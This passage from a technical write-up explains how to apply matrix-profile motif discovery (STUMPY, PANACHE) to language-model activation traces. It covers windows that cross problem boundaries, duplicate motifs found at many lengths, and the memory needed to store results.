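| 4 | 0.6% |
| 40 | 7.6% |
| 400 | 79% |

At 400 tokens, four out of five windows therefore span text that the model never processed as one sequence. These windows can also produce convincing motifs. If every problem begins with the same instructions and ends with an answer in the same format, the transition between problems recurs at all 39 boundaries.

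The analyst can prevent this by placing a missing value (NaN) between the texts, because STUMPY excludes any window that contains one from the matches. The repeated instructions can still match one another, so the analyst may also want to remove them from the trace after running the model on the full text. STUMPY can also compare two texts directly by finding the nearest neighbour in one text for each window in the other. This limits the results to patterns that recur across problems.

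Even a single problem has a boundary between the prompt and the model's answer. Only 399 windows, about 2 percent, cross it at the longest length, but a match between the prompt and the answer often means that the model has restated the question.

### One motif at many lengths

A search over many lengths reports the same repeat many times. An exact 100-token repeat contains 97 windows of 4 tokens, 96 of 5 tokens, and so on up to one of 100 tokens. Each occurrence therefore contains 4,753 windows, all with perfect matches. Exclusion zones remove many of these matches, but usually only among windows of the same length.

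Published methods deal with this in different ways. Linardi and colleagues don't allow motif sets of different lengths to contain windows with the same start, but they still allow a fragment that starts one token later. *Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths* works from the closest match downwards and skips any window that an accepted motif covers. This removes fragments if the whole motif comes first, but if a fragment scores slightly better, the list can contain both. The rule can also remove a real short pattern inside a long one, such as a carrying step inside a long addition, even if the short pattern recurs elsewhere.

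Comparing the distance between the two occurrences is safer. If a repeat starts at tokens 1,000 and 5,000, each of its fragments also recurs 4,000 tokens later. The analyst can group overlapping matches with the same separation and keep the longest one that still stands out from chance matches of its length. A carrying step that also occurs at token 12,000 has other separations, so it stays on the list as a separate motif. Allowing the separation to vary by a few tokens would help when one occurrence contains an extra word, but larger differences require a method that allows stretching.

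### Memory

The complete pan-matrix profile of one trace has about 8 million entries. STUMPY stores each distance in eight bytes, so the matrix takes up about 64 megabytes, not counting the neighbours' positions. PANACHE would need about a gigabyte if its memory use grows in proportion to the number of lengths.

Keeping the complete matrix for all 4,096 traces would take 260 gigabytes, almost 1,600 times the 164 megabytes that the activations take up at two bytes per value. Most of the matrix entries describe windows without a close match. If the analyst processes one trace at a time and keeps only the 100 best pairs at each length, with two positions and a distance for each pair, the results take up about 2 gigabytes for all 397 lengths, or about 110 megabytes for the 22 lengths.
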